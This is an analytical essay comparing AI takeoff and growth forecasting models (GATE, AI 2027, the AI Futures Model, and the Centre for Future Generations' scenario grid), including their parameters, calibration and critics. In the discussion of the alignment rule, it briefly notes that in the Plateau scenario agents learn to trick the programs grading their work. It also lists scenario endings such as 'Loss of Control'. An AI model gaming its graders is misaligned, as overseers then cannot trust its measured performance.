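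If the parameters are correlated, that chance is higher. GATE's equations connect compute to algorithms within a run, but the user still sets most parameters separately, and whatever makes ideas hard to find in chip design may well make them hard to find in software too. The default set-up does handle one such dependence, by setting the range over which automation proceeds to 55% of the distance, in logarithms, between the largest training run of early 2025 and the requirement for full automation. A user who lowers that requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^33 therefore shortens the range from 5.9 to 4.0 powers of ten.

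Numerical failures can leave gaps in the scenario set. The program finds the planner's best choices by repeatedly improving an initial guess, and it may not reach a solution for extreme parameter values. The runs that fail are therefore likely to be the extreme ones, which are the most needed in a stress test. An earlier version of Epoch AI's documentation advises users who get an odd result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result persists.

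Users should also record which defaults they used, because the documentation implies a φ of about 0.11 for software while the paper lists 0.32. Erdil and colleagues calculated 0.32 from a λ of 0.4, then cut λ to 0.14 without adjusting φ. Once A has risen a hundredfold, growth is slower by a factor of 1.7 with the documentation's value and 4.4 with the paper's.

### Results with the three additions

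*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's default run, growth in world product can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50–70%. The paper defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in under three years. Stronger bottlenecks between tasks usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

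In the same run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore switched on three additions that should slow growth.

The first covers the external benefits of research. A company that makes a discovery captures only part of its value, so private investors spend less on research than would be best for society. GATE represents this by dividing research spending by a "wedge", which Potlogea and Ho set to 10. Because the exponent is only 0.14, research still produces 72% of the growth with a tenth of the effective spending. This probably helps explain why they found that the wedge barely changed investment in 2025.

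The second addition makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go. In the test, they give a 50% chance to a limit of 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to full automation. They rule out the lower limit once AI passes it. Epoch AI's documentation gives another example, in which investors put 50% on a limit of half of all tasks, 30% on a limit of four-fifths and 20% on full automation. After AI passes the halfway point, the remaining probabilities become 55% and 45%. (The updating rule in the paper would give 60% and 40%.)

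The highest limit on automation that investors consider is always the true one. In the test, investors fear that automation will stop at 30%, but it never does. A user can make it stop there by setting 30% as the only possibility, but investors would then know the limit from the start. Either way, investors never bet on full automation and turn out to be wrong, so GATE also leaves out an early collapse of investment.

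In the third addition, workers never change tasks. If AI supplies unlimited work on 40% of tasks, W rises to 2.2 times its level without automation, compared with 3.7 times when all workers can switch tasks. Real labour markets lie between these extremes.

With all three additions turned on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, similar to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

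The result near full automation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the additions no longer matter by then. Investors have no doubts left, and displaced workers have no human tasks to move to. The world can by then build AI labour as it builds capital, so growth depends mainly on how fast it can add chips and machines. Explosive growth at that point follows largely from the assumption that enough compute can automate everything.

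The 12% figure is more informative, since human work still limits most tasks at that stage. But AI has already passed 30%, so the investors in the test know by then that full automation is possible. The equations also include a fixed supply of land or natural resources, which would slow growth, but the test left it out. The paper gives it a default weight of zero and a maximum of 0.3. At 0.3, doubling both labour and capital would raise output by only 62%.

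The investment results are harder to believe. In the default run, the planner's best choice for 2025 is to spend $25 trillion on AI, nearly a quarter of world output. The first two additions together reduce that share to around 15%. Epoch AI's starting estimate of actual spending on compute is $200 billion a year, or about 0.2% of world output.

Potlogea and Ho cannot identify the main cause of this gap. They mention expected regulation, taxes, the cost of robots and herd behaviour among investors, and accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. This inference seems weak because the planner in the default run is certain that every task can be automated, while real investors are not. The gap also makes the dates in any run less reliable, because each run starts with a building boom that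 did not happen.

Epoch AI advises against using GATE for dates or precise numbers. The model's announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), recommends reading the results as a qualitative description of how AI could affect the economy. The documentation calls the results conditional forecasts that do not represent Epoch AI's own views. The *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further work.

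### What every run has in common

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of the numbers in a model's equations, while structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the equations are right or whether the model is missing something important. A user who varies the requirement for full automation from 10^33 to 10^41 operations explores parameter uncertainty. In every one of those runs, a single quantity, effective compute, still determines which tasks AI can do. Erdil and colleagues make the same distinction and say that trying more parameter values cannot fully address the structural problems.

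Agreement between runs is therefore limited evidence. If 900 of 1,000 runs show explosive growth, the result is robust to the parameters that the user varied. But the runs are not independent, because an error in a shared equation affects all of them. The additions change the structure a little, particularly the choice between workers who move freely and workers who never move, but most of the model stays fixed.

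Data is the clearest omission from GATE, which has no stock of text that training can use up. Epoch AI's documentation includes better data in software efficiency. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out data shortages could make automation arrive too early in the model. They think this problem is especially serious for tasks that AI must learn through physical experience, where data is expensive.

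A user could imitate a data shortage by lowering the ceiling on A from 10,000 to 100. Software progress would then slow as A approached 100, regardless of how much data the training runs had used. In reality, larger training runs need more data, so the scenario with the fastest growth in compute should run short of data first. In GATE, adding chips would not make the shortage start sooner.

The size of training runs is another example. Erdil and colleagues cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit runs larger than about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. In the default set-up, full automation requires about 10^34 effective operations of training. Even with algorithms at their ceiling of a 10,000-fold gain, that would take 10^30 physical operations, which is within that range. The model has no equation for this limit, so the default run doesn't slow down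 when it gets there.

GATE also simplifies the economy in other ways. It has no competing AI companies, so it cannot represent a race between them or a dominant company that holds back a product. The list of tasks is fixed, although people might find new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. Regulation in the model cannot reserve an occupation for people. Technology outside AI does not improve in the model, and AI does not speed up research in other fields. Erdil and colleagues say this last omission may make the growth estimates too low.

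### The critics and Epoch's reply

Potlogea and Ho report criticism from both sides. Sceptics object that growth would be slower than in GATE because companies take time to adopt new technology, physical work requires robots, and AI companies with market power might restrict supply. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

Some AI researchers think GATE is too conservative. They expect AI to improve its own software very quickly, without many more chips and before the wider economy has changed much. In GATE, AI can improve software only indirectly, by raising the economic output that funds research. Software could therefore improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000%.

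Potlogea and Ho reply that they took a standard growth model, added the engineering of AI and several of the sceptics' objections, and still found large accelerations more often than not. They worry that adding more bottlenecks until growth looks normal would amount to choosing the answer in advance. They reject estimates below 1% and above 99% for the chance that growth above 30% a year is possible this century.

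The reply works well against sceptics who rely only on Baumol effects, because GATE includes those effects and growth still accelerates. It is less convincing against those who point to robots or slow adoption, because no run includes either. Criticism from both sides does not show that the model is about right, since the omissions may not cancel out. A shortage of robots might delay automation by decades while faster software brought it forward by only a few years, or the reverse, and GATE has no parameter for either.

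## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: one detailed path and a distribution of paths

In GATE, AI can speed up software research only by making the economy richer. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has built two works around a more direct loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors, April 2025) is a story that follows one path. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation that draws many sets of parameters and calculates a path from each.

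### A single path

In the story, AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer appear in mid-2025 and are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, then focuses on AI that can help with AI research, to stay ahead of China and its American rivals. By the end of 2026, AI makes the company's software research 1.9 times as fast. During 2027, AI takes over all the coding and then all the research, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. The story has two endings, which diverge in late 2027.

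A path like this has a causal order, which a table of growth rates lacks. It also ties the drivers together by giving revenue, compute and research speed each a value at a given date, so a reader can ask whether OpenBrain could afford the chips it uses. But one path doesn't show how much any of those values matters. If OpenBrain had half the compute, superintelligence might come a year later or not at all, and a reader would need a second path that differed in compute to see which. The AI Futures Project says its later scenario, *AI 2040*, contains five plans, each with its own timeline.

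In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. The authors aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. The story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication his median for the automation of coding was 2028.

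### Ten likely steps

The cost of detail is the conjunction problem, in which a chain of likely steps is unlikely as a whole. For ten independent steps with a 90% chance each, the chance that all ten happen is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The steps in an AI story usually depend on one another, however. Suppose there is an 80% chance that deep learning keeps improving quickly, in which case each step has a 98% chance. If it doesn't, each step has a 58% chance. Each step on its own still has a 90% chance, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90. But the chance of all ten is now

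0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.58^10 ≈ 0.65

The common cause nearly doubles the chance of the whole story. If one condition decides all ten steps, that chance is 90%. Negative dependence between the steps lowers the chance, and it falls to zero if exactly one of the ten steps, not necessarily the same one, fails every time.

This correction applies only if each 90% is the probability of a step considered on its own. If a forecaster estimated how likely each step was *given all the earlier ones*, the estimates already account for the dependence, and the probability of the whole scenario is 35% even if the steps share a cause. People who defend a long scenario by saying that its steps are correlated should check whether their estimates were already conditional on the earlier steps.

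Dates make the problem worse, because events can happen in the predicted order but not in the predicted months. A fairer way to judge a story with dates is therefore by whether events follow its order, and how fast.

### Scoring the story against 2025

Kokotajlo had used this format before in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* rates as mostly right. Some of the errors were in timing. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. This is a good record, although one success by one author is weak evidence that the format works.

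The scoring of the newer story is more systematic. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with events and calculates a pace for each, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story. Overall, reality moved at about 65% of the story's pace. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
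| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 are about compute, which mostly grew on schedule. The authors thought this gave compute too much weight, so they averaged within categories first, which gives 58–66%.

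Errors in the original forecast also affect the score. The published graph of coding time horizons contained a mistake. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Real progress ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published curve, and 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected one.

The forecast for the speed-up of research scored badly for a similar reason. The authors wrote AI 2027 before METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, published a trial in which AI tools slowed software developers down. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the original estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high, and that the revised estimate for late 2025 is about where the authors had thought the field already was. According to a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the low score comes mostly from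 this change in the starting level, and much less from slow growth.

The authors use this pace to adjust the story's dates. In AI 2027, takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace, 0.65, gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allow for slower growth in compute and research staff, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

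Stretching the calendar this way assumes that all the drivers slow by the same factor, and in 2025 they did not. Revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted, while the SWE-bench score rose from 72% to only 74.5% instead of 85%, a fifth of the predicted gain. A single multiplier keeps the scenario's links between drivers even though the evidence suggests that some of them are wrong.

Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but some were easy. For example, companies already trained models on written rules of behaviour when the story was published, as the authors note. More importantly, AI does not yet have much effect on research in the story's 2025, so a good score for that year is weak evidence about the events of 2027. The authors also graded their own predictions. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to test influential takeoff models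 and compare their predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate modelling.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was a forerunner of the simulation. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated that AI able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. If effective compute grew 15x a year, that increase would take about 3.4 years. AI that helped with research along the way would shorten that time.

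Davidson also drew his parameters at random many times, and the resulting *Monte Carlo analysis* gives an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100. His central settings put AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since grown faster than he expected. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so new inputs alone moved the date by about a decade.

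Davidson's model and GATE both base the compute needed for AGI on comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Model instead extrapolates METR's time horizons, on the view that benchmarks are now better evidence than brain comparisons.

### How a run of the AI Futures Model works

Each run takes as inputs a leading AI company's compute and human research staff over time. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training models, running experiments and running AI coders. Effective compute, E, again depends on training compute and software efficiency, S.

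A run has three stages, although the equations are the same in each. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The modeller picks the time horizon that such an AI would need, and the model extrapolates the time-horizon trend to find the effective compute at which AI reaches it. During this stage, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as E grows. More coding labour lets the company run more experiments, but only up to a point, because experiments also need compute.

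The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group calls this skill research taste. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence.

The feedback works through two equations:

research effort = research taste × experiments run

growth of S = (research effort) × S^(−β)

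AI coders raise the number of experiments, and AI researchers raise the value of each one. Both make S grow faster, which raises E, and a higher E improves the coders and researchers. The exponent β is positive, so progress gets harder as S rises.

How far coding can speed up research depends on how well labour can substitute for experiment compute, on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree. The AI Futures Model's median setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so coding labour and experiment compute are slight complements. As coding labour becomes more abundant, the shortage of experiment compute limits how much additional coding can achieve, and later progress depends mainly on research taste.

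### Correlated draws

The distribution of paths comes from Monte Carlo sampling, with parameters that Lifland and Kokotajlo each set separately. They base some of the values on data and describe the rest as intuitive guesses, so the share of runs with a given outcome reflects their beliefs.

The parameter draws are partly correlated. The modellers linked the draws for how quickly AI improves at coding to those for how quickly it improves at research taste. Some other parameters affect a run both before and after AI takes over coding, so they connect early and late progress even without correlated draws.

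Suppose only better taste speeds up research, and let b be the time one doubling of the speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about five times as long as the first. If b is 0.7, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the whole series would finish in 3.3 times the length of the first doubling if nothing else slowed progress. b is 1.2 with Lifland's median parameters and below 1 in 38% of his runs.

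The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* had a b of about 0.7, and 17% of the new runs are at least that aggressive. That share rises to 35% among runs in which a superhuman coder (a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder) arrives in 2027. The two shares would be equal if early and late progress were independent. A planner preparing for early automation of coding should therefore give a very fast takeoff afterwards about twice the weight it has across all runs.

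Kokotajlo doubts that the correlation has the right sign. He suggests that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, so takeoff could be extremely fast. If he is right, the simulation has too few runs in which automation comes late and takeoff is fast.

Other combinations are missing from the model. It assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, so no run has methods advancing while usable text runs out. It also lacks GATE's link from a richer economy to more investment in chips. Lifland uses his own judgment to correct for such omissions. He moved his median for the full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. He also raised the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because AI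 might automate hardware production too.

Changes to the equations have mattered more than changes to the parameters. The timelines model published alongside *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder at its median settings, and the new model gives December 2031. About one of those five years comes from new parameter estimates, one from slower expected growth in compute and staff, and three from modelling AI's help with research differently. The old model left out the compute that experiments need and any increase in the difficulty of software progress. These omissions, and a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up, affected every run.

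### Disputes over the equations

Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the AI Futures Model depends far too much on one of its 33 parameters, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing this parameter could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

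Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings. If each takes four months, the total is 3.7 years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 2.3 years. If each later one takes 10% more, the total is 6.2 years.

Critics of the older timelines model had complained in 2025 about a related problem, that its forecast barely depended on what AI could currently do. When each doubling takes less time than the last, the starting point hardly matters. In the 2.3-year case, an AI that started 2,000 times lower would need 22 doublings instead of 11 but would take only about nine months longer. The reply was that the medians in the critics' own test ranged from 2027 to 2035, which is a large difference.

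Kokotajlo defends the accelerating curve by arguing that, at a constant doubling time, AI would never outperform people on tasks of every length, and he expects that it eventually will. This is a good reason to think that the doubling time will shrink at some point, but it does not show that this will happen in the next few years. When Kokotajlo made the doubling time constant and left his other settings unchanged, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034 in the model, five years later than before. With the faster recent doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030.

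Kwa also questions how the model combines labour and compute. He prefers the Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each to a power and multiplies the results. Lifland told him, roughly, that the group had not used it because infinite compute would then produce infinite progress even with a fixed amount of labour, which Lifland considered implausible. Kwa doesn't find it so implausible, and adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10–100x over the period that matters. With equal weights on both inputs, ten times the compute raises output 3.2x under his form and 2.9x under the group's, while a hundred times the compute raises it 10x and 6.8x. The choice therefore makes little difference in most runs but could matter in the fastest.

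Kwa's model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032, and he concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement suggests that those results do not depend heavily on time horizons, but it gives less support to the assumptions that both models share. Kwa took his parameter values partly from other timelines models, and like the AI Futures Project he leaves out the wider economy.

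He also draws his basic parameters independently. He finds that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research. If each has a 20% chance, both occur 4% of the time when they are independent, but up to 20% when they are correlated. He is confident that any reasonable model gives superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people slow it down, but that confidence may depend partly on his drawing the parameters independently.

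### The forecasts in 2026

The group brought its dates forward three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. After METR updated its tasks and new models continued the fast trend, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by just over six months, and it reflects a judgement about what the horizon means rather than a new measurement.

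By August the dates had moved only slightly, but the method had changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including the dispute over the shape of the curve. They added two other ways to estimate the compute an Automated Coder would need. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. They first subtract 1 from the speed-up factor so that an AI that gives no help counts as zero.

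The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3x to 3x plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February they had graded the same effect as behind schedule. All of them now think that, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029.

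The update leans heavily on one estimate for one company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He also reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to whether a compute shortage will slow research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

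Other data from inside the companies, however, suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend imply. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that real work is messier.

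Both findings could be correct, because METR estimated how fast capabilities improve, while Naam looked at how long a task AI can finish alone. Researchers might work much faster by giving AI many short tasks, even if it still fails at most long ones. In *AI 2027* and the original AI Futures Model, research speeds up as AI becomes able to finish long tasks, because the time horizon determines when AI can take over coding. If research speed and time horizon no longer rise together, speeding up or slowing down the scenario's timeline will not make it match events, and a simulation would need to vary the two separately.

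## The Centre for Future Generations: five scenarios from 512 combinations

GATE and the AI Futures Model use equations to keep their drivers consistent. A team without such a model can use morphological analysis, which involves listing each driver's possible states, writing out every combination and crossing out the inconsistent ones. The method suits questions with many dimensions that have no natural units, such as whether governments cooperate, and Norway has used it in planning its security policy. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used it to build a set of scenarios about advanced AI for policymakers.

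The method saves work because people check pairs of states instead of whole combinations. Ten drivers with four states each make 1,048,576 combinations but only 720 pairs of states. Ruling out one pair, such as an arms race alongside close cooperation between governments, removes 65,536 combinations. The drawback is that a pair can only be kept or ruled out, whereas cross-impact balance analysis scores how strongly each state favours or hinders another.

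### From 25 candidates to nine parameters

The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. (The published lists include only 22.) It kept nine that it considered as causally independent as possible, so that each would add something different to the scenarios. It set aside "upstream" parameters, which influence the nine, and "downstream" ones, which mostly follow from them. Job losses, for instance, are downstream because they depend largely on how much AI can do by itself.

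Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question.

| Parameter | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on leading closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
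| Scalable alignment | Developers have a method that keeps AI to their goals even when people can no longer judge its work accurately |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 operations |
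| US–China escalation | Both governments have launched big projects, for example with investments above $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on developing the most advanced models |

Yes-or-no questions leave out degree and timing. A research speed-up of 2.9 times counts as "no" and one of 3 times as "yes", and the answer doesn't show whether automation comes in 2027 or 2032. The team added the timing back when it later wrote out each scenario year by year.

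### From 512 combinations to 280

Nine yes-or-no parameters have 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and published four rules for doing so.

One rule removes unsolved alignment without automated AI research. Fixing two parameters leaves seven free, so the rule removes 2^7 = 128 combinations. Another removes US–China escalation without automated AI research, which is also 128. But 64 combinations break both rules, so together they remove

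128 + 128 − 64 = 192

and leave 320. A further rule removes combinations with a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no multilateral agreement. The earlier rules do not involve these three parameters, so exactly one in eight of the remaining combinations fits the description. That removes 40 more and leaves 280.

The rule about open-weight models is harder to count because the team's explanation contradicts the pairing printed next to it. The team says it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist *without* large-scale misuse, but the printed pairing is open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, which is the case the team wanted to keep.

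The filter raises the share of combinations that include automated AI research from half to 80% (224 of 280), because two of the rules apply only where research is not automated. That 80% is not a probability, and the Centre decided against giving its scenarios likelihoods.

Some strange combinations also remain. In 112 of the 280 (40%), AI can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do routine multi-step office tasks. This could happen if AI became far better at programming than at everything else, but 40% is too large a share for that possibility. The team may have dropped such cases when it grouped the combinations, though none of its published rules excludes them.

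### From 280 combinations to five scenarios

The team expected about ten archetypes to give enough variety without overwhelming readers. Ten archetypes covering 280 combinations would each represent 28 on average. The team used judgement to group the combinations, asking for each cluster whether changing another parameter, such as the availability of open-weight models, would alter the policy implications. If not, it merged the variant into an existing storyline.

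The published set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Main development | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow but useful applications | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few American companies sell capable agents and dominate the market | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
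| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident pushes governments to coordinate on safety | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete for the lead with state-backed projects | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges the five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development, and describes their positions as approximate. The result is close to the two-by-two grid that morphological analysis was meant to improve on, but with far more thought behind each position.

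Twenty outside experts, none of them directly from industry, reviewed the drafts. Their comments added at least one future that the grid could not represent. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long rivalry without direct conflict was also possible, and both became endings. None of the nine parameters specifies whether a war breaks out, so the same combination among the 512 can lead to either ending.

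### What the filter cost

The Centre's rules remove combinations that could never happen, combinations that are unlikely, and combinations that are possible but less interesting to policymakers. Removing the first kind doesn't reduce coverage, but removing the other two excludes futures that somebody may later need.

The team justifies only the front-runner rule by saying that the combination it excludes is impossible, and that argument fails when the front-runner is Chinese. An American developer that is a year ahead of all its competitors is also a year ahead of China, so the US lead cannot be narrow. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, the leading American developer is behind, which counts as "less than 1 year ahead", so both conditions hold. Read literally, the rule removes every future in which China has a clear lead and no agreement exists. A European government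 that depends on American AI might well want to test its plans against such a future. The explanation of the rule is also confusing, because it describes the narrow lead as a US lead of *at least* a year, which an American front-runner could easily have.

The escalation rule removes futures as implausible because the team thinks AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research would bring. But governments also spend money on what they expect AI to do, and $10 billion is not much for either of these two governments. Both could launch large projects to automate research and then fail.

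The Centre's own notes describe another route to the same result. The team explains that it classed a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan as upstream because losing Taiwanese chips would hinder the growth of compute and make an arms race more likely. Less compute makes automated research less likely, so one event could produce both halves of the pair the rule excludes.

The team justifies the alignment rule by arguing that, without automated research, AI is less likely to become highly capable and act by itself, so misalignment is less dangerous. Taken literally, the rule keeps only the slow futures in which somebody has solved alignment, which seem less likely than the ones it removes. It works better as a decision to ignore alignment when progress is slow, and the published scenarios fit that reading. In Plateau, for example, agents learn to trick the programs that grade their work,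 which suggests that developers have not solved alignment.

The team says it also dropped harmless open-weight models because they were less relevant. It accepts that they are plausible but considers misuse more useful for planning, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That choice is sensible for a stress test of cyber defences but poor for an official deciding whether to ban powerful open-weight models, because the official also needs to see what a ban would give up if the models turned out to do little harm. A Bright Winter shows cheap open models being useful, but the companies in that storyline mostly release older or smaller ones.

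The team published its rules, so an analyst with a different question can restore combinations that the rules removed. This would be easier if the team had labelled each rule by whether it removes impossible, implausible or irrelevant futures.

### Why progress slows

The nine parameters do not include compute, algorithms or data. The team classed the supply of AI chips as upstream, along with a global recession and the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of high-quality text. Algorithmic efficiency does not appear on the published lists, although automated research would presumably raise it.

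There is a good case for leaving these causes out of the grid. If it included both the data wall and automated research, many combinations would differ only in a cause whose main effect the grid already records. Adding the data wall and chip supply alone would quadruple the grid to 2,048 combinations, and using all 25 candidates would expand it to 33.6 million. Omitting these causes gave the team scenarios that differ in ways an official can easily see, such as who controls AI and whether governments cooperate.

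But the effects of a common cause remain correlated even when the cause is left out. If plentiful chips made both automated research and powerful open-weight models more likely, the two would occur together more often than if they were independent. The grid includes this combination, but anyone judging it from the nine parameters alone would underestimate how plausible it is.

The greater loss comes from merging futures in which progress slows for different reasons. These all look the same in the grid, with a "no" for automated research. Plateau combines several causes in one storyline: high-quality data runs out, synthetic data is expensive and disappointing, agents fail at long tasks, businesses take years to adopt AI, and a trade war and a weak economy put investors off. In A Bright Winter, a huge training run in 2027 brings only modest gains, and AI shares crash.

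This storyline includes an early collapse of investment, which GATE, the RAND positions and MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios all leave out. It combines that collapse with a shortage of data, so the set covers only one of the three ways these two causes could slow progress. No scenario shows investment collapsing while data is plentiful, or data running out while investment continues.

The right response to a plateau depends on its cause. If data ran out but investment continued, companies would still have plenty of chips to generate new data or serve more users. If chips ran short, existing models would also become harder to run, and whoever already owned chips would gain power. If the only cause was a loss of investment, progress might resume soon after investors returned. An agency that tested a plan for public data centres against Plateau would learn whether the plan worked in that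 storyline, but not which cause the result depended on.

Upstream drivers do return in the other storylines. In Big AI, companies also run short of internet text, but they offer users deep discounts in exchange for data on their interactions with AI, and progress continues. An AI incident slows the growth of compute in Diplomacy, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in Hot War. The set therefore contains several reasons for a slowdown, but each is tied to a particular political situation. The invasion, for instance, happens only during an arms race, so a planner can't separate the effect of losing the chips from the effect of the race.

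The team set the growth of compute by hand to suit each storyline. The largest training run initially grows by 2.5x a year in Plateau, 3x in Big AI, 3.25x in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5x in Take-off, and the growth rate then declines in all five. All five start below the roughly 5x a year that Bengio and colleagues estimate for recent years. Faster AI progress always comes with faster growth in compute, so the set has no scenario in which better algorithms produce a take-off while compute grows slowly. Whether that is possible depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. If compute had been one of the core parameters, the grid would have contained that combination, and the team would have needed a reason to remove it.

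### Kilian's survey of AI risks

An earlier project used a much larger grid and relied on a survey for its scores. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, which gives

4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544

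combinations. (That makes 46 conditions, although the paper counts 47.) The dimensions include some of the technical causes that the Centre left out. One covers whether current methods are enough for general AI, and another whether the decisive push comes from better use of existing compute, a new insight or a new kind of data.

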